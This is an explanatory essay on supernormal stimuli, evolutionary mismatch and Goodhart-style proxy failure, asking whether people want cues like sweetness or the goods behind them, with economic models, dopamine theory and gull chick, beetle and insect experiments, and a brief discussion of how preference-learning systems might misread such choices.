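# Supernormal stimuli, evolutionary mismatch and whether people want the cue or the good behind it

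## Cues, goods and the question for anyone who infers preferences

People's appetites respond to things they can see, taste or hear. A person who eats a doughnut does so partly because it is sweet, and human beings like sweetness because, for most of their evolution, sweet foods such as ripe fruit were rich in energy and hard to find. Sweetness is a cue, or proxy, which means a perceptible feature that attracts an animal or a person and that in the past went with a useful good. The underlying good that it indicated, here nourishment, is the target. Sexual images and the signs of a coming win at gambling work in a similar way, since the first used to indicate an actual mate and the second a real gain. Manufacturers can now produce many such cues cheaply and sell them with little or none of the good. Biologists, psychologists and philosophers have each asked, in their own terms, whether people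 who buy these products want the cue or the good. The question now also matters in practice because computer systems infer people's preferences from their behaviour and act on the result.

### Four descriptions of one choice

Someone who eats a doughnut could want at least four things. The most remote is descendants, since natural selection preserved the taste for sugar because people who had it left more children. Nourishment is a nearer one. Nearer still is sweetness, whatever comes with it, and the last is the pleasure of eating, to which the doughnut is only a means. When people lived on wild food, the four usually occurred together, so an observer who watched someone eat ripe figs could not have told which one the person wanted. Watching someone eat a doughnut is not much more informative, because a doughnut is sweet and pleasant, contains plenty of energy, and doesn't prevent the eater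 from having descendants.

Of the goods that people might want behind a cue, descendants are the easiest to rule out. Natural selection shaped appetites by their effect on fitness, which is success in leaving descendants, but organisms need not be trying to achieve fitness. Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *The Past Explains the Present*, call the idea that they are a "seductive error" that confuses two levels. Selection resembles goal-seeking because it is a causal process with feedback. Some mechanisms in the mind really do seek goals, in that they represent a state of the world and adjust behaviour until it comes about, but that state need not be a number of offspring. On their account, past conditions explain the whole design of an appetite, so it continues to serve fitness only where the present resembles the past. The entry *Adaptation Executors* on the forum LessWrong gives an example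 from food. If taste buds aimed at fitness, people who ate too many calories and too few vitamins and minerals should lose their taste for cheeseburgers and start to crave lettuce, but they don't. Some people do want children very much, but that desire is separate from their appetite for food.

Choosing between nourishment and sweetness is harder, and philosophers of mind have argued over a version of the problem since the 1980s. Teleological theories of content hold that what a mental state is about depends on its biological function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives a standard example, a frog that darts out its tongue at anything small, dark and moving. On Ruth Millikan's theory, the frog's visual state represents frog food, because snapping fed the frog, and so helped preserve the mechanism, only when food was there. David Papineau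 reasons similarly that a desire is satisfied by the effect that past selection favoured it for producing. By that rule, a craving for doughnuts is a craving for nourishment, and someone who gets the sweetness without the nourishment has not got what they wanted. But the rule could also make a desire for sex a desire for babies or bonding. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that a person may want sex without wanting either, even though they may be what mattered for fitness.

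Paul Pietroski's 1992 story of the kimu raises the same problem. The kimu are colour-blind creatures until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that red things trigger. These kimu enjoy the sensation, and every morning they climb the nearest hill to get it from the sunrise or from flowers. Predators called snorf hunt in the valley at dawn, so the climbers survive and the mutation spreads, though a kimu may never have seen a snorf and might not recognise one. Millikan accepts her theory's implication that the brain state represents something like "fewer snorf this way" and that no kimu represents red at all. Carolyn Price has defended this reading by arguing that wanting to avoid snorf is a better reason for climbing a hill than wanting to look at something red. Pietroski's test would be to plant a red flag in a crowd of snorf, which the kimu would then eagerly join. Anyone who thinks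 the kimu wanted safety has to say that they cannot register a snorf as a snorf when they are near red things.

The story is invented, and people, unlike the kimu, can find out what is in the valley. But it suggests looking for cases where following the cue and getting the good require different choices. There may also be no single correct level of description. Bergman (2024) holds that teleological theories can tolerate some indeterminacy in what a mental state is about, and others have suggested that everyday explanation and brain science may need different descriptions of the same state. Leaving the question open may be fine for someone who only wants to describe the doughnut eater, but it is harder for someone who has to decide what food to put on the counter.

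### What a learner would supply

A preference learner is a system, usually an AI, that infers what people want from their choices, ratings or words. Examples include a video site that counts what its users watch and a chatbot whose developers train it on users' approval. The simplest method is revealed preference, an idea from economics, which treats a person's choices as their preferences and makes no allowance for error. If a person takes a doughnut when there is an apple beside it, the learner infers that they prefer the doughnut. This ranks the two items but doesn't show which property of the doughnut led the person to choose it. The learner needs that information to select something for the person that wasn't one of the original options.

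Suppose a system that infers preferences observes someone eating a doughnut. If it infers that the person wants sweetness, it will supply syrup, which is sweeter than any doughnut. If it infers a desire for nourishment, it will take away dessert. If it infers a desire for descendants, it will oppose contraception, which lets people have sex without the offspring that caused sexual appetite to be selected for. If it infers a desire for pleasure, it might supply a drug that gives the feeling without the food, if one existed. Observing a thousand more doughnuts being eaten would not show which inference is right, because each doughnut provides sweetness, energy and pleasure together. The nourishment inference is wrong about a person who knows what a doughnut contains and still wants one on Saturdays, even though it looks like the benevolent choice.

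People can also want a thing without much liking it. Wanting is the pull towards the thing, and liking is the pleasure of having it. The two usually go together, but a smoker may crave the next cigarette and barely enjoy it. The psychologists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson have built a theory of addiction on this separation. Because choices reflect wanting, a learner that relies on revealed preference has good evidence about wanting but only indirect evidence about liking, and it cannot detect when liking has faded.

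### How cue and good come apart

A supernormal stimulus is an artificial or exaggerated cue that draws a stronger response than the natural one the response evolved for. The Dutch ethologist Niko Tinbergen coined the term for dummies that he and his students offered to animals, including gull chicks. In *Supernormal Stimuli*, Barrett extends the idea to people, who, unlike Tinbergen's birds, make the dummies themselves. Her examples range from sugary drinks, French fries and huge-eyed stuffed animals to diatribes about menacing enemies, and she counts obesity, television addiction and the wars of the past century among the results. This stretches the idea a long way. The cue in a sugary drink is fairly clear and can be compared with the sweetness of fruit, but it is much less clear what the natural stimulus would be in the case of a war, or how anyone would make the comparison.

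Even the doughnut fits the idea imperfectly. Unlike a plaster egg, which contains no chick, it does contain energy, which is much of what sweetness used to indicate. *The Evolutionary Mismatch Hypothesis* (Li, van Vugt and Colarelli, 2018) distinguishes two changes in the mind's inputs. Modern inputs may differ from the old ones in quantity and intensity, or they may have lost their old connection with fitness. Both changes apply to the doughnut, which is sweeter than most fruit and gives energy to people who already have enough.

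An evolutionary mismatch is a trait that helped in the environment where it evolved but is harmful or useless in a new one. In *Evolutionary Mismatch, Stress, and Competition*, Yong, Lim and colleagues (2026) describe the taste for sugar as an if-then rule: if there is sweet-tasting food, eat it immediately. This rule worked well where food was scarce and would soon be gone. As stated, the rule ignores how much the eater has already had. Real appetites do have a limit, since people get full, but evidently not a strict enough one. Yong, Lim and colleagues sort mismatches by where the rule goes wrong. The cue may be stronger or weaker than it was; something else may have replaced it, as street lamps replace the moon for a moth; or the cue may be unchanged but the behaviour it triggers may have become dangerous, as when migrating birds fly their usual routes into glass.

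The "or nothing" in the definition is contested, because some researchers count only harmful cases as mismatch. *Evolutionary Mismatch and How To Evaluate It* (Lloyd, Rao and colleagues, 2024), a tutorial that had circulated for years as a white paper by Lloyd, Wilson and Sober, restricts the term to harmful consequences, usually for fitness but sometimes for welfare. A 2016 "teleofunctional" reply in the journal *Biology & Philosophy* defined mismatch as occurring when a change in the environment keeps a trait from producing the effects that selection favoured it for, whether or not the animal is worse off. Mice in a house without cats would then be a case of mismatch, since there are no cats for them to escape. Bourrat and Griffiths, in *The Idea of Mismatch in Evolutionary Medicine*, agree with the white paper because every definition they have met in the scientific literature makes mismatch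 a loss of fitness. For questions about wanting, the choice between fitness and welfare as the measure of harm matters more than how either side words its definition. Contraception lowers fitness but many people are glad of it, so it is a mismatch if harm is measured by fitness and quite possibly not if it is measured by welfare.

Under Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, a measure that tracked a goal stops tracking it once people pursue the measure itself hard. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives the example of an academic department that tries to maximise its publications. At first its research improves. Later its members, who have limited time, publish many variations of the same paper, and the count keeps rising while the research gets worse.

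The damage done by maximizing only part of what matters depends on the starting point, as a small numerical example from Neth shows. Let *x* stand for happiness and *y* for beauty, let the true value of a situation be *x* + *y*, and suppose limited resources require that 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, with neither quantity below zero. The best available situation has both at about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. Someone who can measure only happiness, and maximizes it, ends with *x* at about 4.25 and *y* at zero. That total of 4.25 is a loss if they started with 3 of each, but a slight gain if they started with 2 of each. Appetites may well work the same way, so that the same pursuit of sweetness can leave a hungry person better off and a well-fed one worse off.

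John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, use the name proxy failure for the general phenomenon, which they trace through neuroscience, economics and ecology. They claim that whenever rewards or selection depend on an imperfect proxy, a pressure arises that tends to make the proxy a worse guide to the goal, though the divergence is often only partial. In an interview with the University of Bonn (2023), the team named competitive markets as one check on this pressure, because a firm whose internal performance indicators led it to make unusable products would not survive. Competition does much less to correct the proxies that customers rely on. If buyers respond to sweetness, a bakery that tracks its sales accurately will be under pressure to add sugar, because sweeter products will sell better.

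### Three questions

Ordinary purchases don't show whether people want the cue or the good behind it, so the useful evidence comes from situations that separate the two. The questions to ask are whether the cue alone is enough to attract people, whether they still choose it when they know the good is missing, and what they choose when the cue is hidden or weakened.

Experiments on aquatic insects answer two of these questions unusually clearly. Insects that fly in search of water appear to find it by polarised light. Lloyd and colleagues describe experiments from 2010 in which Gábor Horváth's group offered such insects solar panels, which reflect polarised light even more strongly than water does. The insects preferred the panels and even laid eggs on them, so the cue was enough without water. When the researchers added white, non-polarising borders to the panels, the attraction fell by a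 factor of 10 to 26. The experiments can't answer the remaining question, because there is no way to tell an insect that a panel is dry.

People can be told that a cue lacks the good it usually signals, and their response is evidence of what they wanted. If someone gives up a sweet on learning that it has no food value, they were at least partly after nourishment, and their earlier choices were mistakes by their own standards. If they keep eating it, they may value the sweetness for itself, knowing what it lacks, or the craving may simply not respond to knowledge, as with a smoker who knows the risks. Choices made away from the cue help to tell these apart. Someone who puts doughnuts on a shopping list with none in view probably wants them in a way that someone who buys them only when passing a bakery may not. This test can err in both directions, because a craving can persist when the cue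 is absent, and people can forget something they really enjoy until they smell it again.

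## Why natural selection made people want proxies, and how proxies fail

If selection shaped appetites by their effect on fitness, why don't people simply want descendants and treat everything else as a means to them? Such people would eat because they understood that food keeps a parent alive, and they would care about sweetness only as information about food. Economists have offered several answers, which help explain why a person can want a cue for itself and keep wanting it after it stops being useful.

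### A taste that corrects a bad estimate

Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, reduce the problem to a single decision, in which a person accepts or rejects an option such as a chance to eat. Selection favors success, which here means surviving long enough to reproduce. Accepting leads to success with probability *p*, and rejecting leads to it with probability *q*. Both probabilities vary between occasions, because food is sometimes close and safe and sometimes guarded by a rival. The best rule for fitness is to accept whenever *p* − *q* is above zero.

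The person can't observe *p* or *q*, so they estimate each from noisy signals and subtract the second estimate from the first to get *d*, their estimate of *p* − *q*. Success is worth 1 to them and failure 0, and the act of accepting is worth *y*, whatever happens afterwards. They therefore accept if *y* + *d* is above 0. When *y* is zero, they eat only if they think it will help them succeed, and when *y* is above zero, they also like eating itself. Selection acts on *y* because people whose tastes lead to more successes leave more descendants with the same tastes.

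The best value of *y* depends on what is true when the person is undecided, which happens when *d* equals −*y*. Samuelson and Swinkels prove that fitness is highest if the true difference *p* − *q* averages zero in those cases. If it averaged more than zero, people who liked eating slightly more would do better, because they would accept in some cases where accepting helps. The best *y* is zero for someone who processes information perfectly. When such a person judges two options equal, they are equal on average, so any extra liking would only lead to worse choices. Someone who makes errors could also do best with *y* = 0 if they happened to be right at the point of indifference, but that coincidence would have to recur in every kind of situation they met.

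Selection could in principle have improved the estimates instead. Samuelson and Swinkels assume that it can do this only crudely, so that a person has to interpret every signal by the same rule, however reliable its source. They argue that a slightly stronger liking for carrots is a small change, which can spread without anyone knowing why carrots are useful, whereas inborn knowledge of vitamin A and its effects on health would take vastly more trial and error to evolve. People can't learn such things quickly enough either, since even many generations of ample food are poor evidence that there will be no famine next year.

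Arthur Robson argued in 2001, in a paper that Samuelson and Swinkels summarize, that people who valued only descendants would have too small a sample to learn from. They would have a handful of children, years apart, and eat thousands of meals in between, so they would learn almost nothing from the births about which foods are worth finding. People who value certain nutrients for their own sake can learn something from every meal.

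A useful taste can become harmful when the environment changes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people in the ancestral environment underrated eating by 0.2, so that when they estimated the difference it made to their chance of success as *d*, the true difference was *d* + 0.2. Selection then favours a taste for eating of *y* = 0.2. A person who estimates the difference at −0.1 still eats, because 0.2 − 0.1 is above zero, and this is the right choice, because the true difference is +0.1. A descendant in a modern shop, with plenty to eat and a label to read, also estimates the difference at −0.1, but now the estimate is correct. The descendant still has a taste of 0.2, so they eat too, and lower their chance of success by 0.1.

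The shopper has made a mistake by the standard of fitness but not by their own, since *y* is part of what they want and they had the facts right. Someone who eats sweets in the false belief that sweets are healthy is different, because better information would correct that belief. It would change the shopper's choice only if it lowered the estimate below −0.2.

A strong urge may mean that the good behind it was important, or that people were bad at judging when to do without it, so *y* is not an exact measure of how valuable eating used to be. If people judged the value of an act correctly, they would need no taste for it, however valuable it was. And a taste can be useful even where people usually overrate the act. Suppose the true difference is 0.1 + 0.5*d*, where *d* is the person's estimate. Someone whose estimate is typically 0.6 is then too optimistic, because the true difference is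 0.4. The best *y* is still 0.2, because the taste matters only in doubtful cases, and eating does more good than harm until *d* falls to −0.2. If the estimates were even less informative, with a true difference of 0.1 + 0.1*d*, the best *y* would be 1, and the person would almost never refuse. Samuelson and Swinkels think blinking is like this. People can hold off for a few seconds at most, presumably because their ancestors hardly ever had good reason not to blink.

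### What the eater doesn't know

In this model a taste makes up for poor reasoning. Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, reach a similar conclusion about people who reason well but lack some of the facts. They use the metaphor of a principal called Nature that chooses what an individual will want. Nature has information about whatever stayed constant over many generations, for example that fatty food is a vital source of energy. The individual has local information, such as where the prey is today and how strong it looks. If people were born with Nature's information as well, they would only need to want offspring. If natural selection could have fitted a separate desire to every local circumstance, people could have been automatons. Rayo and Robson find neither realistic. They prove that, under certain conditions, individuals make the best choice that the two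 sets of facts allow if they want offspring and also want particular actions for their own sake, to a degree that reflects Nature's information.

Suppose the best number of portions to eat is *s* + *t*, and fitness falls with the square of the distance from that number. The eater can observe *t*, but only the long record of selection reflects *s*. An eater who wants only offspring, and has no reason to think *s* is above or below zero, will eat *t* portions. If *t* is 5 and *s* is 2, they eat five portions when they should eat seven. If they also have a liking for food worth 2*s*, or 4, per portion, they maximize −(*x* − 5)² + 4*x*, which gives *x* = 7, even though they still don't know *s*. If *s* later changes to −1, the best number drops to four, but they keep eating seven.

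The people in Rayo and Robson's model make no avoidable errors in the environment that shaped them, so all their later overeating comes from the change of environment. The people in Samuelson and Swinkels's model made some bad choices even in their original environment, because one taste had to serve in many situations. Both models support the view that people want some proxies for their own sake. Neither can show how much of the appetite for a doughnut is such a taste and how much is a belief about what doughnuts do, because a choice depends only on the sum of the two.

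### The bowl on the table

Samuelson and Swinkels also use their model to explain temptation. They suppose that ancestral hunters could judge the dangers of a hunt fairly well but judged the value of eating poorly, since famine could follow years of plenty. A strong taste for meat would have sent them on reckless hunts, and a weak one would have let them walk away from meat that was already there. A better arrangement is a moderate taste plus a penalty, *z*, for not eating food in plain view. The penalty doesn't affect the decision to hunt, because at that point there is no meat to pass up.

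Their everyday example is a bowl of cashews. A person with *y* = 0.2 and *z* = −0.15 thinks that eating the nuts would be worth −0.3. If the bowl is out of sight, they leave the nuts in the pantry and their utility is 0. If the bowl is in front of them, eating gives 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1 and abstaining gives −0.15, so they eat, though they would have been better off if nobody had put the bowl out. Samuelson and Swinkels stress that this conflict is not only a product of modern life, since the same arrangement helped people whose food was scarce. The example also complicates inferring what someone really wants from choices made away from the cue, because this person's preferences are consistent and include a preference about whether the bowl is on the table.

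### Which kind of failure is sugar?

The shopper with the old taste is a case of mismatch. Under Goodhart's law, pursuing the cue itself breaks its link with the good. The AI researcher Scott Garrabrant distinguishes four ways this can happen, all of which can be illustrated with fruit.

In regressional failure, the cue equals the good plus some noise, so anyone who picks the highest value of the cue partly picks noise. The sweetest fruit in a basket is probably nourishing, but less so than its taste suggests. In extremal failure, the cue is a good guide over its usual range but becomes unreliable far outside it. Causal failure occurs when someone changes the cue without changing the good, for example by dyeing a fruit red instead of letting it ripen. Adversarial failure occurs when another party, with aims of their own, learns which cue people use to choose and supplies that cue, like a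 trader who dyes unripe fruit to sell it.

Garrabrant classes the human appetite for sugar as an extremal failure, because it developed where sugar was scarce and became harmful when people made sugar plentiful. A critic objects that sugar was, and still is, a good proxy for calories. People's ancestors would have benefited from Twinkies, so the signal has not been corrupted. On this view, the problem is that the preference has no upper limit, although eating more sugar eventually does harm. The critic would apply Goodhart's name only to cases where the cue and the good separate within the familiar range, as when an artificial sweetener supplies sweetness without calories. Garrabrant replies that a preference which fails at high values is what he means by extremal failure. He concedes that a change of environment counts only if the proxy reached its new level because people were pursuing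 it.

The two sides have different targets in mind. Sweetness in sugar still indicates calories, but it no longer indicates what is good for the eater. If the underlying good is nourishment, meaning what the body needs, Garrabrant has the stronger argument. The critic is still right that the remedy would differ, because people need a better signal if theirs is false but a limit if it is accurate. A sweet made by a company that wants to sell more of it is arguably adversarial as well.

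### Dopamine as the brain's proxy

John and colleagues apply Goodhart's law to the brain. They describe a regulator that pursues a goal by rewarding or selecting agents according to a proxy. The proxy is likely to fail when the reward matters to the agents and they can raise the proxy without advancing the goal. One of their business examples is the Lincoln Electric company, which paid its typists by the keystroke and apparently found them tapping the same key through their lunch hours.

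On this account, the regulator in the brain is a circuit that prioritises some behaviours over others. The agents are neural representations of actions and things, which compete for attention, time and energy. Dopamine is one of the proxies, and the goal is the organism's fitness or wellbeing. Bursts of dopamine accompany unexpected rewards and strengthen the representations of whatever led up to them. A drug that directly raises dopamine strengthens the representation of taking the drug, whether or not it did the person any good. With repetition, the brain becomes less sensitive to dopamine, so the user needs larger doses and values everything else less. No part of the process has to intend anything. John and colleagues think excessive unhealthy eating works similarly. The evidence is clearest for drugs, which interfere with brain chemistry directly, whereas food acts through taste and digestion.

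Tuomas Pernu, in a commentary printed with the article, asks whose desires determine whether something has failed. He writes that addiction is a success for the dopamine system, and in a "willing addict" it might be a success for the whole person too. He suggests judging failure from the standpoint of the larger system. John and colleagues reply that proxy failure is always relative to a choice of regulator, goal and agent, and that no single level is the correct one. They also don't think the larger system always deserves priority. When a market profits from products that addict people, they would put the individual's goals first. The same event can also be a failure at one level and a success at another. For example, dieters buy aspartame because it defeats the old function of the sweet receptors.

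The reply is fair, but if the analyst chooses the goal, a finding of proxy failure is no evidence that the person wanted that goal. The economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy argued in 1988 that addicts' drug-taking reflects their preferences. John and colleagues point out that neural proxy failure cannot occur on that assumption.

Ainslie (2024), in *Behavioral proxies compete by the time courses of their rewards*, argues that the theory leaves unclear how addiction differs from any other pursuit of a goal, since the same reward process drives both. Fitness can't distinguish them, because birth control increases welfare but reduces offspring. He proposes a standard based on the person's own preferences, by which a proxy has hijacked someone if the preference it produces is only temporary, and a real goal is one that survives such episodes. He suggests that temporary preferences arise because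 people overvalue whatever is near or fail to anticipate how strong an appetite will be once something arouses it. In their response, John and colleagues agree with another of his points, that a proxy can become a goal in its own right, and give money as an example.

Ainslie's standard is useful because an observer can check it by asking or watching the same person at different times. But the cashew eater's preference is also temporary, since it appears and disappears with the bowl, and on Samuelson and Swinkels's account nothing in that person has malfunctioned. A reversal shows that someone is in conflict, but not which preference the person should follow. The standard would also treat an addict's craving as simply a goal if the craving never stopped.

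### Sellers in competition

Commercial supply can make such conflicts more frequent. In another commentary, *It's the biology, stupid! Proxy failures in economic decision making*, Sacco (2024) argues that the brain's valuation system evolved where resources were limited, and that modern production and marketing have made an open-ended pursuit of dopamine possible.

Yudkowsky (2007), in *Superstimuli and the Collapse of Western Civilization*, had earlier explained why sellers would keep making their products more tempting. A candy bar contains more concentrated sugar, salt and fat than anything in the ancestral environment. Sellers have less incentive to make it healthy, because buyers can taste sugar but not healthfulness. Video game makers have a reason not to ruin their customers, who have to keep paying the subscription. But they also compete with each other, and Yudkowsky guesses that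 a game 5% more addictive might take half of a rival's customers. The pressure to outdo the current best product therefore continues well past the ancestral range, and past the point where the product begins to harm people. Customers can refuse, but he thinks refusing uses up a limited supply of willpower, which evolved for weaker temptations. The idea that willpower gets used up has since done badly in large replication studies, though his argument requires only that refusing takes some effort.

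Several readers replied that customers aren't so passive. People who find candy too tempting can choose a workplace without a vending machine. One wrote that he had never bought *World of Warcraft* because he expected to become addicted to it. If enough people are like him, a game can lose sales by being too compelling. Another wrote that distilled liquor caused generations of serious abuse wherever it was new, until people became somewhat adapted to it, and that alcohol addiction is still widespread. According to one reply, economists' models keep finding that self-control devices, such as avoiding vending machines, are good enough unless people underestimate how much they need them. That exception may be large, since addiction treatment commonly begins with people admitting that they have underestimated the problem.

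A supermarket that puts candy by the checkout is harder to avoid than a vending machine. The optimistic answer was that a competitor could attract customers by hiding its candy. Judging by the cashew figures, this may not happen often. The person who gives in is worse off than if the bowl had been absent, and the person who resists is worse off still, but the shop makes a sale to the first and loses nothing on the second. A rival gains only from shoppers who foresee the problem and care enough to change shops. Safer products face a similar obstacle. One reader had suggested that games would evolve to stop killing their players. Another answered that a game that killed 15% of its players a year could make its owner rich by drawing everyone away from a duller one that killed 10%. The percentages are absurd, but the second reader is right that harm to the industry as a whole would not stop any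 one company.

### Whether proxies distort what people value

People get proxies from the institutions and devices around them, as well as from evolution and sellers. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls it value capture when a simplified metric replaces a complex value, as when someone who cared about their health comes to care about their step count. As Neth reports, Nguyen objects that the metric distorts the value. Neth agrees, since a proxy by definition leaves something out, but doubts that this settles whether people should use one. A proxy may be the only way to act on a value that is too complicated to measure. Neth thinks we need to establish when maximizing a proxy makes matters worse.

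Part of the answer is a theorem that Neth takes from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020). If resources are limited and someone maximizes a proxy completely, everything the proxy omits falls to its lowest possible level. The person then misses the best outcome if that outcome includes some of what the proxy omits. They end up worse off than at the start only if they already had enough of some omitted good that losing it outweighs any gain. In the earlier example of happiness and beauty, this was true of the person who began with 3 of each but not of the one who began with 2.

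The theorem applies only loosely to evolved appetites. People get full and want things besides sugar, so they rarely maximize sweetness in the way the proof requires. Neth's most practical suggestion suits these appetites better: to pursue the proxy until things start to get worse, then stop and look for a better one. But this depends on noticing the harm. Someone who eats too much at dinner feels it within the hour, while damage that builds up over decades is hard to notice. Value capture can keep people from noticing at all, because a person who judges their health by their step count will see nothing wrong as long as the count keeps rising.

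## What gull chicks, beetles and frogs respond to

Experiments on animals show more clearly how cues attract, before knowledge complicates the response. An experimenter can offer a newly hatched gull a cue without the good it normally signals, and the chick can't question that cue the way a person can ask whether their step count still tracks their health.

### The red patch and the red rod

Adult herring gulls have a yellow bill with a red patch near the tip of the lower half. Their chicks peck at the patch, and the parent responds by regurgitating food. The cue is the look of the bill, and the underlying good is a meal.

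In *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study*, Tinbergen (1948) argued that inborn behaviour responds only to a few features of a situation, which he called sign stimuli. The robins David Lack studied attacked a bundle of red breast feathers in their territory but ignored a complete stuffed young robin with a brown breast. For gulls, Tinbergen relied on a small test from 1937, in which Friedrich Goethe showed chicks two stuffed heads, one with its red patch painted yellow. Two chicks from the nest pecked 66 times at the head with the red patch and 26 times at the other. Goethe had also seen chicks peck at cherries and red rubber soles.

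Tinbergen then tested many more models, and he and A. C. Perdeck published the main report in 1950. They showed newly hatched chicks a series of model heads, each slightly altered, and compared how much the chicks pecked. A long, narrow bill drew more pecks than a normal one. The most effective model hardly looked like a gull. It was a slender red stick that tapered to a point, with three white bands painted around it near the tip.

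Textbooks more often cite a different part of the work, in which chicks supposedly preferred a red patch on a model's yellow bill to patches of other colours. In the figures Tinbergen first published, in Dutch in 1948, they had pecked more at a black patch. He later blamed his method, because he had shown the red-patched model more often than any other, and he adjusted the data to allow for this. Machteld (2013), a former doctoral student of the Leiden biologist Carel ten Cate, recalls that Tinbergen left his data sheets and models behind when he moved to Oxford. Ten Cate compared the sheets with the publications and found that Tinbergen's accounts had departed further from the data over the years. Some of ten Cate's students then suggested repeating the test.

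*Tinbergen revisited* (ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues, 2009) reports two experiments with gull chicks. In the first, the researchers copied the original procedure and showed the red patch more often than the others. Red again failed to come first, because the chicks saw it so often that they lost interest. In the second, they showed every model equally often, and red came first while the order of the others didn't change. Tinbergen had described this second experiment in later publications but had never carried it out. His guess was about right, although his data did not establish it. Anyone who ranks preferences by counting responses could make the same mistake, since the count also depends on how often each option appears.

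### What makes the rod attractive

The correction concerns only the colour of the patch, not the rod. But Tinbergen and Perdeck hadn't tested the rod's advantage statistically, and for decades hardly anyone examined why it existed. Ross-Smith (2009) studied both problems in a closely related species on the island of Flat Holm for a doctoral thesis at Cardiff University, *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*. One experiment added the features of the rod, one at a time, to a flat card model of an adult's head. The 22 chicks tested had hatched in an incubator and had never seen a parent.

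| Model | Mean pecks in 30 seconds | Gain over the ordinary head |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary head | 10.4 | |
| Bill as thin as the rod | 10.5 | 0.1 |
| Bill twice as long | 11.1 | 0.6 |
| Red bill with a yellow spot | 13.9 | 3.5 |
| Three white stripes on the bill | 17.1 | 6.7 |
| Complete rod | 20.9 | 10.5 |

The stripes contributed most, although no gull of this group has white stripes on its bill. The four gains add up to about 11 pecks, close to the rod's advantage of 10.5, as if the chicks responded to each feature independently and summed the results. Chicks could do this without having a mental picture of a parent. Exaggeration had a limit. Among rods from 1 to 12 millimetres thick, chicks pecked most at those of about 3 to 4.5 millimetres.

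The rod's advantage over the ordinary head depended on which other models the chicks saw. In a companion experiment where most of the models had three of the rod's four features, the rod received 22.0 pecks and the ordinary head 20.1, which is not a reliable difference. Ross-Smith suggests that seeing a run of highly attractive models had made the chicks peck more overall.

Tinbergen and Perdeck suggested that the rod works because it exaggerates how the parent's bill looks from below, where the bill appears narrow and the red patch long and thin. A chick crouching in the nest may first see the bill from this angle. Ross-Smith tested the explanation with a model of the head as seen from underneath, which should have received more pecks than the ordinary profile if the explanation were right. It received 16.2 pecks, compared with 17.1 for the profile and 21.7 for the rod. The explanation also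 doesn't account for the white stripes, or for chicks that respond supernormally in species whose adults have no red patch.

Ross-Smith favours the explanation that the rod resembles food. Gulls feed very young chicks soft prey, including, on Flat Holm, ragworms, which are reddish, thin and segmented. When she offered chicks various food items, they tended to choose those that shared the rod's stripes, colour or thinness. Earlier researchers had noticed that ring-billed gull chicks call to model heads but peck vigorously at rods while staying nearly silent. The explanation doesn't fully match the results, because worms have many segments but the chicks mostly didn't distinguish a rod with three stripes from a fully striped one. Ross-Smith also couldn't rule out the neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran's proposal that the preference is a by-product of how the chick's nervous system works.

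If the food explanation is right, the most famous supernormal stimulus may be a dummy worm rather than an exaggerated bill, and calling it supernormal would mean comparing it with the wrong natural object. The chick would still get nothing to eat, but it would be responding to a sign of food itself rather than a sign of a parent that brings food.

Other gulls respond differently. *Pecking of Laughing Gull Chicks at Models of the Parental Head* (Hailman, 1962) reports that a long, thin bill received 20.7 pecks a minute and a normal one 26.8, though only nine chicks were tested and the difference was not significant. Hailman also put simulated food in the bill of a detailed model, which should have signalled a meal more directly, and expected more pecks. Instead, the rate fell from 23.3 pecks a minute to 1.9, and the chicks turned away and hid, seemingly frightened by the food. The food was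 white, and black-headed gull chicks had pecked more when another researcher used red food.

### A preference that nothing selected

An animal can prefer an exaggerated cue even if exaggeration never benefited it or its ancestors. The explanation starts with generalisation, which means responding to a new stimulus because it resembles a familiar one. When an animal learns that one stimulus brings a reward and a similar one doesn't, it often responds most strongly to a third that differs even more from the unrewarded one. Psychologists call this peak shift. In Hanson's 1959 experiment, pigeons learned to peck at light of 550 nanometres and to ignore slightly longer wavelengths. They later pecked most at about 540 nanometres.

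Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose an animal finds food behind a bar 10 centimetres long and nothing behind a bar of 8, and applies both lessons to bars of similar length. For a bar of length *x*, its tendency to respond is 100 × exp(−(*x* − 10)²/8), and its tendency to hold back is 80 × exp(−(*x* − 8)²/8). The strength of its response is the difference between the two. At 10 centimetres this is 100 − 49, or 51. At 11 centimetres both tendencies are weaker, but the tendency to hold back has fallen more, so the difference rises to 88 − 26, or 62. The animal therefore responds more to a bar it has never seen than to the one where it found food. At 13 centimetres the difference falls to 29, so the preference for longer bars has a limit, as the chicks' preference for thicker rods did.

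Gull chicks peck at rods without any training, so learning can't fully explain the response. Staddon (1975), in *A Note on the Evolutionary Significance of "Supernormal" Stimuli*, extended the reasoning to evolution, with natural selection in place of training. Birds that sat on pebbles smaller than their eggs would have left fewer young, so selection would have weakened the response to small objects. It would not have weakened the response to eggs twice the natural size, because birds never encountered them. The bias could then persist unnoticed until someone gave birds a giant plaster egg.

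*A century of generalization* (Ghirlanda and Enquist, 2003) reviewed experiments from ethology and psychology and found no difference in principle between peak shift and supernormal stimulation. Ghirlanda and Enquist's earlier model, in *The Geometry of Stimulus Control*, covers both inborn and learned responses by representing every stimulus as a pattern of activity in the sense receptors. The arithmetic of the bars is too simple, because it implies that a finer discrimination should push the peak further. If the unrewarded bar were 9 centimetres long, for example, the peak would move from about 10.9 to 11.1. *Generalization of color by chickens* reports the opposite in young chickens that learned to tell rewarded colours from unrewarded ones: their preferences shifted less after a fine discrimination than after a coarse one.

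Peak shift differs from the evolved tastes in Samuelson and Swinkels's model, which exist because they once led to better choices, since the taste for an 11-centimetre bar never brought the animal any benefit. An observer who saw this choice might conclude that the animal values length and offer it a 13-centimetre bar, which it would like less than the original.

### Beetles on bottles

Responding to the wrong thing does more harm to some Australian beetles. In 1983 the entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz reported that male *Julodimorpha bakewelli* were trying to mate with discarded beer bottles. The bottles were brown and had small glass bumps near the base, which reflected light much as the female's pitted wing covers do. Gwynne and Rentz put four of them on open ground, and within half an hour two had attracted males. The beetles stayed until someone knocked them off, and one held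 on while ants bit it. The beer itself did not attract them, and neither did a wine bottle of a different brown.

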